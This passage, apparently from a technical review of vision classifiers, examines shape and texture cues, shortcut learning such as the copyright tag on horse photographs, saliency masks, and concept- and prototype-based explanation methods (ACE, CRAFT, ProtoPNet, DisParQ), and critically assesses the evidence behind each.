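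The ResNet-50 with basic training did far worse after the finer shuffle than after smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the earlier experiment made this look like a reliance on texture. Better training removed much of the weakness in the same design, though some other convolutional networks still had it. The transformers roughly matched or somewhat outperformed the better-trained ResNet-50, and CLIP came closest to people.

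The comparison between columns is less secure, because the changes weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Part of the gap between 27.6 and 79.5 may reflect this difference. They acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. In a further test that weakened two cues at once, networks did best when shape was left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour, which supports their ranking.

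Local shape is also compatible with the BagNet account. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the pieces of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels across, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel squares lie entirely within one piece. Shuffling them therefore damages nearly all the patches a BagNet would use, and a sharp fall in accuracy doesn't show that a network relies on anything larger. The pieces of a 3 by 3 grid are about 75 pixels across, large enough for many heads and wheels. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when these pieces were shuffled. People kept 96.5%, so recognising a rearranged object doesn't prove that the viewer can't use the arrangement.

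*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises further problems with the conflict test. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score for shape preference as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. On the original conflict pictures, convolutional networks recognised an average of 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when they could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, but 20% and 30% when the choice was restricted. Calculated from these averages, the share of shape answers among those that matched either the shape or the texture rises from 16% to 40%.

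Kim and colleagues replaced pictures whose cues conflict with 6,000 pictures that each show one cue clearly. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, test texture. They scored each cue separately by averaging 1/r, where r is the correct class's place in the network's full ranking of classes, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores 0.25. Convolutional networks put the correct class first for 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures, so they could use both cues. Because the two figures come from different categories, their difference doesn't measure a preference for texture in recognising any one object.

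### The same pieces in two arrangements

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested arrangement more directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to create sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one order and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

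A network that adds up evidence from individual pieces can't pass this test, and BagNets did score close to chance. That also makes it unlikely that the other networks succeeded by using patterns along the joins. Across 86 networks, the scores varied widely, even between transformers with similar accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
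| ViT-B/16 | Images with class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |

All three networks can use attention to combine distant regions, but the results suggest that how much they do so depends on training. Doshi and colleagues checked this in DINOv2 by limiting which patches could exchange information within a layer. The score dropped sharply when each patch could use only those up to two patches away, especially if the limit applied in the middle layers. It hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant ones.

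The ViT trained on class labels may have scored low partly because of the style of the pictures, which are generated paintings on grey backgrounds. A network trained on ImageNet's photographs may do poorly on such pictures whatever the arrangement. SigLIP probably saw many more paintings during training. Even so, the high scores are hard to explain without sensitivity to arrangement.

Shape preference in the conflict test was a poor proxy for this ability. Training on stylised pictures greatly increased the preference for shape but had little or no effect on the anagram score, so a network can stop relying on texture without learning how the pieces of an object fit together. Across all the networks, shape preference and anagram score had a correlation of 0.64.

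### The copyright tag on the horses

Some patterns that recur with a class aren't on the object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reports a case from a comparison between a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, one of the strongest kinds of bag-of-features model. The Fisher vector classifier describes small regions of a picture by their edges and records how they differ from a learned vocabulary of 256 typical patterns. It does this for the whole picture and for seven sections of it, so it has some information about position, unlike a pure bag of features. A linear classifier then uses these differences to classify the picture.

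Both classifiers had to find 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC photographs. The deep network had a mean AP of 72.1, compared with 60.0 for the Fisher vectors, but the gap varied:

| Object | Fisher vectors (AP) | Deep network (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Bach and colleagues made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels. The method works backwards through the classifier, sharing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they get relevances of 4 and 2.

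For sheep, the maps highlighted the wool in the Fisher vector classifier and the animal's outline in the deep network. The researchers infer that the deep network did better because it could model the sheep's shape. This evidence is fairly weak. They illustrate it with two photographs, and tests of other saliency methods have shown that a map can emphasise edges even when the classifier doesn't depend on them. The Fisher vector maps highlighted the water for boats and the bottom left corner of the picture for horses, where there was a small copyright tag.

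About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, mostly because they came from the same website, and nobody had noticed in years of research with the collection. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the tag's effect by editing pictures. When they removed it from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added it to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier identified a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

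Looking at maps one by one is slow, and a single odd map doesn't show how common a shortcut is. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to find strategies that many pictures share:

1. Make a relevance map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use the links to divide the maps into groups.
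4. Estimate how many groups are clearly separate, and inspect examples from each.

In step 4, the method computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the links. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. If a few links join the groups, those four eigenvalues are only close to zero, but you can still tell the number of groups from the jump between the fourth eigenvalue and the fifth.

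SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other equipment, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The photographs themselves didn't form these groups, so clustering them instead of the maps would have missed the shortcut.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had extended the pictures by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips of sky, which the network learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Extending the pictures differently strongly affected its output. Inspecting the maps by hand had not revealed the shortcut.

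The deep network's training may explain why it didn't use the copyright tag. It was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on a later edition of PASCAL VOC than the one used for the Fisher vectors. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the ImageNet training as one reason for the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that deep networks in general rely more on the object than on its surroundings. Some units in other deep networks respond to backgrounds such as grass, and the aeroplanes show that a classifier can use an accidental pattern when it helps to classify the training images.

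### Texture and part features in one network

A network can prefer texture and still have part detectors. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures that classified by shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture conflicted. After further training on ordinary ImageNet pictures, it classified by texture in 79.7% of these cases, yet it had fewer texture units and more object and part units than before. This result comes from only one network.

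Textures and object parts can overlap. A cat's ear has fur, and a wheel unit may respond to the repeated lines of the spokes. BagNets used beaks and eyes to classify images even though they couldn't use the arrangement of a face. Burgert and colleagues' results fit part features particularly well, since eyes, beaks and sections of wheels are local shapes.

The fingers around the tench, the copyright tag and the blue strips count against the assumption that whatever helps a classifier must be part of the object. The scrambled pictures and the additive evidence count against a different claim, that VGG-16 recognises objects mainly by how their parts are arranged, but neither result rules out some use of arrangement. GoogLeNet's answer matched the texture in 69% of the conflicts, but the network also contains the car detector that responds to windows above wheels. The detector can depend on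 the arrangement within its own receptive field while the final layer adds up evidence from many detectors, largely regardless of their relative positions.

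## Explaining a classification by its parts

Many explanations of image classifiers are lists of parts, such as the head, body and legs from which a network recognised a robin. Such a list combines the finding that some features respond to the same pattern in many pictures with the finding that covering certain regions lowers the class score. Researchers can draw up the list for an ordinary network after training, or build a network that has to classify pictures by comparing parts.

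### A mask that removes the class

Sliding a grey square over an image tests only square regions. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses gradient descent to find the region instead. A mask gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the image is blurred there. Gradient descent adjusts the mask until blurring a small region makes the probability of the class fall sharply.

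The published formulas conflict. The width of the blur at a pixel is σ₀m(u), so m = 1 means a full blur, while the penalty is λ Σ (1 − m(u)), which is smallest when m = 1 everywhere. A program that followed both would blur the whole picture, since that removes the object and incurs no penalty. In Fong and Vedaldi's other formulas, which replace pixels with a plain colour or with noise, m = 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, so the penalty makes sense. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the aim as reducing the class probability while blurring only a small part of the image. If m = 1 means a fully blurred pixel and m = 0 an untouched one, the penalty has to be λ Σ m(u).

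Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, repeat both formulas and add a term of their own. With the penalty corrected, they look for

m* = argmin_m [f_c(Φ(x; m)) + λ₁ Σ m(u) + λ₂ Σ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + λ₃ Σ m(u)(1 − m(u))].

Here Φ(x; m) is the blurred picture and f_c is the network's probability for class c. The λ₁ term keeps the region small. The λ₂ term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours compact shapes. The new λ₃ term is zero when m is 0 or 1 and largest when m is 0.5, so it gives the mask a crisp edge. Swapping m and 1 − m leaves the last two terms unchanged, so the correction affects only the λ₁ term. The program runs for 300 steps with λ₃ = 0 to find a rough region, then for 150 steps with λ₃ = 2.

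Without the smoothness term, the program tends to produce masks that fool the network instead of deleting evidence. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask with swirls along the rim of a cup and another with sharp shapes in the sky that left the pole it should have removed. They countered this by smoothing the mask, optimising it at a coarse resolution and shifting it slightly at random. The finished masks were often small, and for a Pekinese it was enough to blur the face.

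The crisp masks reduced the class probability by 99.96% on average, compared with 99.74% for the original smooth masks and 97.70% for smooth masks thresholded to the same area. All three nearly eliminated the class probability, so the main benefit of the crisp mask is its clear outline.

A mask shows one way to destroy the score, and there may be others. If blurring either the head or the body of a robin is enough, the optimal mask covers only the smaller part and leaves out the other, although the network needs both. The result also depends on the balance between the λ terms. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this balancing by fixing the mask's area and finding the best mask of that size.

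### From masks to visual summaries

One mask explains one picture. Godi and colleagues wanted to know which parts a network relies on throughout a class, so they grouped the masked regions from many pictures into what they call visual summaries:

1. Make a mask for every picture of the class, and treat each connected area of it as a region.
2. Use a separate algorithm to propose boxes that might contain an object or a part, and match the boxes between every pair of pictures by appearance and geometry.
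3. Keep the boxes that overlap a masked region by more than 75%, and drop near-duplicates.
4. Group the remaining boxes with affinity propagation. This algorithm repeatedly scores how well each box could represent the others, until some boxes become the centres of clusters. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.
5. Discard a cluster if its boxes look too different from one another. The threshold is based on the typical similarity of boxes in the class.

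The matching in step 2 sometimes fails for cars that face opposite directions and for animals in very different poses, so step 5 is necessary. The classifier contributes only the masks, and a separate algorithm groups the regions. A "wheel" summary therefore shows that blurring regions containing wheels impairs the network's classification, but not that the network has a single feature for wheels.

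The tests covered 18 ImageNet classes, chosen in similar pairs such as robin and bald eagle. Fifty people named the part that each summary showed. Godi and colleagues measured the disagreement between two people as the share of their combined words that only one of them had chosen. This distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for answers with no words in common. It averaged 0.28 across the classes and ranged from 0.01 for jeans and oboes to 0.68 for saxophones.

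Many of the most popular names were for ordinary parts, such as wheel and windshield for pick-up trucks. For cowboy hats, however, the three names were ear, face and chin. The network evidently recognises the hats partly from their wearers, which the phrase "visual parts" doesn't suggest. People named only the clusters that had survived pruning, so we can't infer from their agreement how many masked regions had no recognisable theme.

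### More summaries and better networks

Godi and colleagues also counted the summaries for four networks.

| Network | Average summaries per class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 | 57.1% |
| VGG16 | 5.5 | 72.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 6 | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.33 | 76.2% |

They conclude that a network's ability to classify is related to the number of distinguishing patterns it can recognise. The counts rank the four networks in the same order as their accuracies, but four unrelated counts would do so by chance once in 24 times. The networks also differ in depth, design and much else, any of which could raise both the count and the accuracy.

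Even if the correlation is real, accuracy could be the cause and the number of summaries the effect. Suppose an accurate network can recognise a truck from the wheels, the windscreen or the bumper alone. The mask then has to blur all three to destroy the score, which yields more regions and probably more summaries. A weaker network that needs all three parts would fail if any one were blurred, so it would yield fewer summaries although it uses just as many parts. Testing whether more parts cause better recognition would require changing the parts a network can use while keeping its design and training data the same.

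In another experiment, closer to an intervention, Godi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier for each AlexNet summary to recognise the pictures in it, about 32 on average. They report that adding these classifiers' scores to the network's own probabilities raised accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes by 1.08 points.

The gain of 1.08 points is hard to reconcile with the size of the test set. It means 540 more correct answers on the 50,000 validation pictures, but the 18 classes account for only 900 of those pictures. If AlexNet was right on 57% of those 900, as it is on ImageNet as a whole, only about 390 were left to correct. AlexNet may have been unusually bad at these classes, or the figure may be a relative gain, which would be about 0.6 points. In either case, there was no comparison with classifiers trained on random groups of the same pictures, so the gain may have come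 from adding classifiers and not from grouping the pictures by part.

### ACE and CRAFT

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced another approach, called ACE, which groups image pieces by the network's activations. ACE takes about 50 pictures of a class and cuts each one three times, into roughly 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through Inception v3, and clusters the resulting activations with k-means. After removing outliers, it treats each cluster as a concept.

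ACE ranks the concepts with an earlier method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV finds the direction in activation space that stands for a concept, then calculates the share of the class's pictures whose score would rise after a small step in that direction. The share doesn't depend on how much the score rises, so a concept that adds 0.01 to the score of every picture gets 1, while one that adds 5 to the scores of four pictures out of five gets only 0.8. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the directions faster and reports that TCAV and ACE still give similar explanations.

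Surprisingly, the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. Adding back only the top five concepts restored accuracy to within 80% of its original level, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes tested, the network classified these images correctly over 80% of the time, which adds to the evidence that classification often requires the pieces but not their arrangement.

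Thirty people picked the odd one out among six image segments, and were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled. When they described a concept in one word, 56% of them on average chose the same word or a synonym. ACE's clusters are therefore coherent, though people agree less about what the clusters show.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lists several weaknesses of ACE. A segment can belong to only one cluster, the filler around it can affect the activations, and the user has to pick the layer. CRAFT uses random rectangular crops instead of segments, because modern networks are often trained on crops. It also selects images by the class the network predicts, even if the prediction is wrong, so that the concepts can explain errors.

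CRAFT finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation. Let A be a table with one row of activations per crop. The method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

A ≈ UWᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Suppose a layer has three units, and the factorisation finds a wheel concept (2, 1, 0) and a grass concept (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (2, 3, 6) then contains one unit of wheel and two of grass. Because no values are negative, concepts can't cancel each other out. The method needs non-negative activations, which ReLU networks provide but most transformers don't. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

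To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number M_i between 0 and 1 and observes how much the class score Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

S_i = E[Var(Y | all M except M_i)] / Var(Y),

the share of the variation that remains, on average, when every other concept stays fixed. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = M₁M₂, so that each concept counts only when the other is present, both indices are 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the shared effect. Over more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in this order lowered the score faster than removing them in TCAV's order.

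A ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT found the concepts of dirt and ski trousers in the picture and mapped where each one was. People who clear snow often wear such trousers in the training pictures, so the error makes some sense.

Fel and colleagues tested how useful explanations were by showing people pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then asking them to predict the network's answers for new pictures. The table gives these people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations.

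| Task | Best saliency map | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a bias in a husky and wolf classifier | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Learn how a network identifies leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Understand errors between two kinds of fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

In the first task, accuracy averaged 94% with CRAFT and 62% without any explanation. For leaves, CRAFT beat the best saliency map by only about one point. In the fox task, people who saw either kind of concept did worse than people who saw no explanation. A coherent list of concepts can apparently distract people when the real cause of an error isn't on it.

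### A network that compares patches with prototypes

ACE and CRAFT analyse a network that already exists. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed to identify bird species, makes the comparison of parts a step in the calculation. Its convolutional layers turn a picture into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of at least 128 numbers at each position. The next layer contains prototypes, which are lists of the same length, ten for each of 200 species. For a prototype p, the layer finds the closest position z in the grid and computes

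similarity = max_z log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)].

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, squared distances of 0, 0.01 and 1 give similarities of 9.2, 4.6 and 0.7.

The last layer adds up the similarities. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a woodpecker's head and 4.392 to its wing. Suppose these are the species' only prototypes, and that a rival species has two with similarities of 2.0 and 1.5. The scores are

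woodpecker: 6.499 + 4.392 − 0.5 × (2.0 + 1.5) = 9.14

rival: 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 × (6.499 + 4.392) = −1.95.

The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero. Without these weights, the scores would be 10.89 and 3.5, and the explanation would no longer include reasoning such as "it isn't a woodpecker, so it must be the other one".

Training uses only species labels. It rewards the network for placing at least one patch of each picture near a prototype of the right species and keeping all patches away from the prototypes of other species. Each prototype is then replaced with the nearest patch from a training picture of its species, so that it can be shown to the user. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement can't change an answer if certain conditions hold, including that the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires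 a lead of at least 13.9, so the proof doesn't cover close decisions.

ProtoPNet gained 2.9 points of accuracy with VGG-19 as its base network but lost 3.5 with ResNet-152. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped pictures to 84.8%, but the user then had 30 prototypes per species to look at. Like a BagNet, ProtoPNet does not use the arrangement of parts in its last layer, since each prototype can match any place in the picture.

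### Whether a prototype matches what it appears to show

The sum is exact, but a user who sees two heads side by side will assume that the network matched them for the same reasons a person would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

One experiment added invisible noise to correctly classified photographs. ProtoPNet then matched its prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and still named the right species. The other experiment compressed the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. A network trained on the resulting set gave high similarity scores to compressed test pictures and much lower ones to the uncompressed originals, although people can barely tell the two apart.

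The noise experiment is less worrying than the compression one, because carefully designed noise can fool almost any network and doesn't occur by accident, whereas compression can differ simply because pictures come from different sources. The network had learned a shortcut based on compression, but the explanation still showed a pair of matching heads. Compression has no location that a box could mark, unlike a copyright tag in the corner. Training on altered pictures made the similarities more robust but lowered accuracy.

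Even the box that ProtoPNet draws around a part is unreliable. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the picture and boxes the highest values, but each value in the map has a receptive field that can cover most or all of the picture. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested the boxes in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They left the pixels inside the box alone and changed those outside to reduce the similarity as much as possible. If the similarity depended only on the boxed part, it would stay the same. They measured how far the box moved, how much the similarity fell and how many prototypes of other classes overtook the one being tested. In one of their illustrations, the similarity fell by 75%.

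These changes are a worst case, so they show only that the background can affect the match. To fix this, Sacha and colleagues run each training picture through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) mentions another proposal, to locate prototypes with a saliency method instead of the enlarged map.

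### What people make of prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on nearly 1,000 people, including those from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, they picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their ratings of the similarity between a prototype and its match also differed from the network's similarity scores.

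*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity values and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how the network reaches its answer. It also considers detailed ratings of vague qualities unreliable. The objection about hidden values is fair, because a user of ProtoPNet would see them, but participants who saw them could have chosen the highest total without looking at the prototypes. The study tested whether the pictures themselves help people spot a mistake, and they helped only a little.

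### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Many repairs try to stop prototypes from duplicating one another. In earlier attempts described by *OPAL* (2026), ProtoPShare merged prototypes, ProtoPool let the network learn how to assign them, and TesNet gave each class its own subspace. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) uses a constraint based on a Stiefel manifold to keep prototypes at right angles to one another, so that they don't collapse into near-copies. Fifty people rated the results as more varied, convincing and concise than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet. Most bird pictures activated three prototypes, and car pictures typically activated four. But prototypes at right angles in activation space can still mark the same place in the picture. For example, a head's colour and its outline could have perpendicular directions, and the user would then see two boxes around the same head.

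In *ProtoSSL* (2026), final-year medical students looking at medical images preferred prototypes learned without labels to those learned with them, although the network that used the preferred prototypes was slightly less accurate. The study suggests that training with labels keeps patterns that distinguish the diagnoses but that people don't recognise as typical. If so, choosing prototypes that people like means giving up some of the patterns that best distinguish the diagnoses.

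The evaluations are hard to compare. A survey of these models, *This looks like what?* (2025), lists the lack of standardised evaluation among their open problems. Some recent tests are also easy to pass. *ProDG* (2026), which adds prototypes to an already trained network, asked people to choose between an explanation based on the network's highest-scoring classes and one based on random classes. A good result would show that the prototypes resemble the picture, but not that the network used them.

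### Discovering parts without part labels

Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to a single species, so the network may have dozens of separate prototypes for birds' heads. *PDiscoNet* (2023) instead uses class labels alone to learn a few parts that all the classes share, such as eight for the animals and objects in PartImageNet. The network produces a map for each part, and the classifier receives only the features collected through these maps, so training favours parts that help to tell the classes apart. The maps follow the outlines of objects less closely than those from a method based on a large self-supervised network, and the background can leak into a part's features.

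A successor called PDiscoFormer uses a vision transformer. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) also removes the class labels. It starts from DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed, and learns a dictionary of 1,024 part prototypes. For each picture, it selects at most 16 prototypes and assigns every position to exactly one of them. It also gives each selected part a code for its appearance, since two wheels can look quite different. A small decoder then learns to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the whole picture from the parts, their positions and the codes.

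A linear classifier trained on the decoder's output reached 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2. Without the appearance codes, accuracy fell by 12.2 points. The codes therefore contain much of the information, and they are harder to describe in words than parts such as a wheel or a head.

The table compares several methods on PartImageNet, all based on DINOv2. Purity is high if each concept stays within one labelled part, and consistency is high if each concept covers the same part in every picture. PIP-Net and ProtoQuant are prototype networks, tested here before being trained with class labels.

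| Method | Concepts in dictionary | Class labels in training | Accuracy | Purity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 50 | Yes | 89.8% | 54.9% | 2.0% |
| TopK SAE | 2,048 | No | 80.5% | 68.8% | 9.8% |
| PIP-Net, first stage | 768 | No | 76.9% | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| ProtoQuant, first stage | 2,048 | No | 85.2% | 82.1% | 7.3% |
| DisParQ | 1,024 | No | 89.2% | 81.5% | 16.3% |

DisParQ has the best balance, but even its consistency is low in absolute terms. The purity comparison with PDiscoFormer is also uneven, because each concept in a dictionary of 50 has to cover more.

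In one test, 120 people saw a prototype and chose which of four regions in a new picture matched it. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a method that names its concepts with text. People can therefore often recognise DisParQ's parts. The test didn't measure whether the parts help people notice a wrong classification, a task on which ProtoPNet's explanations did poorly.

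### Explanations added later and explanations built in

| Method | What the explanation guarantees | What it leaves open | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual summaries | Blurring a picture's whole mask nearly removes the class | Whether each part matters separately | None |
| CRAFT | How the score depends on each concept in the reconstructed activations | What the reconstruction omits | None |
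| ProtoPNet | The similarities and weights add up exactly to the score | What in the picture caused each similarity | From a gain of 2.9 points to a loss of 3.5, on birds |
| DisParQ | Only the parts, positions and codes reach the classifier | What the features of each part contain, and how the decoder combines them | 0.2 points on ImageNet |

Methods applied after training leave the classifier unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy, but they don't guarantee that the explanation matches how it classifies images. For example, CRAFT's concepts reproduce the network's activations only approximately, and the network may rely on information they leave out.

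A built-in explanation describes the calculation of the network it is built into, which is not the original network. If a hospital replaces its existing classifier with a ProtoPNet, the prototypes explain the new classifier's decisions but not the old one's mistakes. DisParQ is a compromise that keeps the original transformer and restricts only what comes after it. However, the transformer's attention has already mixed information from the whole picture into every position, so a region labelled as a bird's head may carry information about the branch the bird is sitting on. Pardyl and colleagues measure a part's importance by removing it from the description and decoding the rest. This shows how much the answer depends on the features assigned to the part, but not whether the information in those features came from the part.

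Exact arithmetic can at least support logical guarantees. An abductive explanation is a set of facts that is enough to fix the answer whatever the remaining facts are, and that would no longer be enough if any fact were removed. In the woodpecker example, without negative weights, suppose the rival's two similarities can't exceed 3 each. The head's similarity of 6.499 is then enough to fix the answer, because similarities are never negative and the rival can reach at most 6. *Beyond L2* (2026) extends such explanations to prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways. However, the guarantee concerns only the similarities, so it would still hold if the head prototype had matched a stomach.

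Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate, which is more accuracy than ProtoPNet or DisParQ loses in these comparisons. But in the same study, explanations of wrong answers often convinced people, so this preference is weak evidence that the explanations are worth the lost accuracy.
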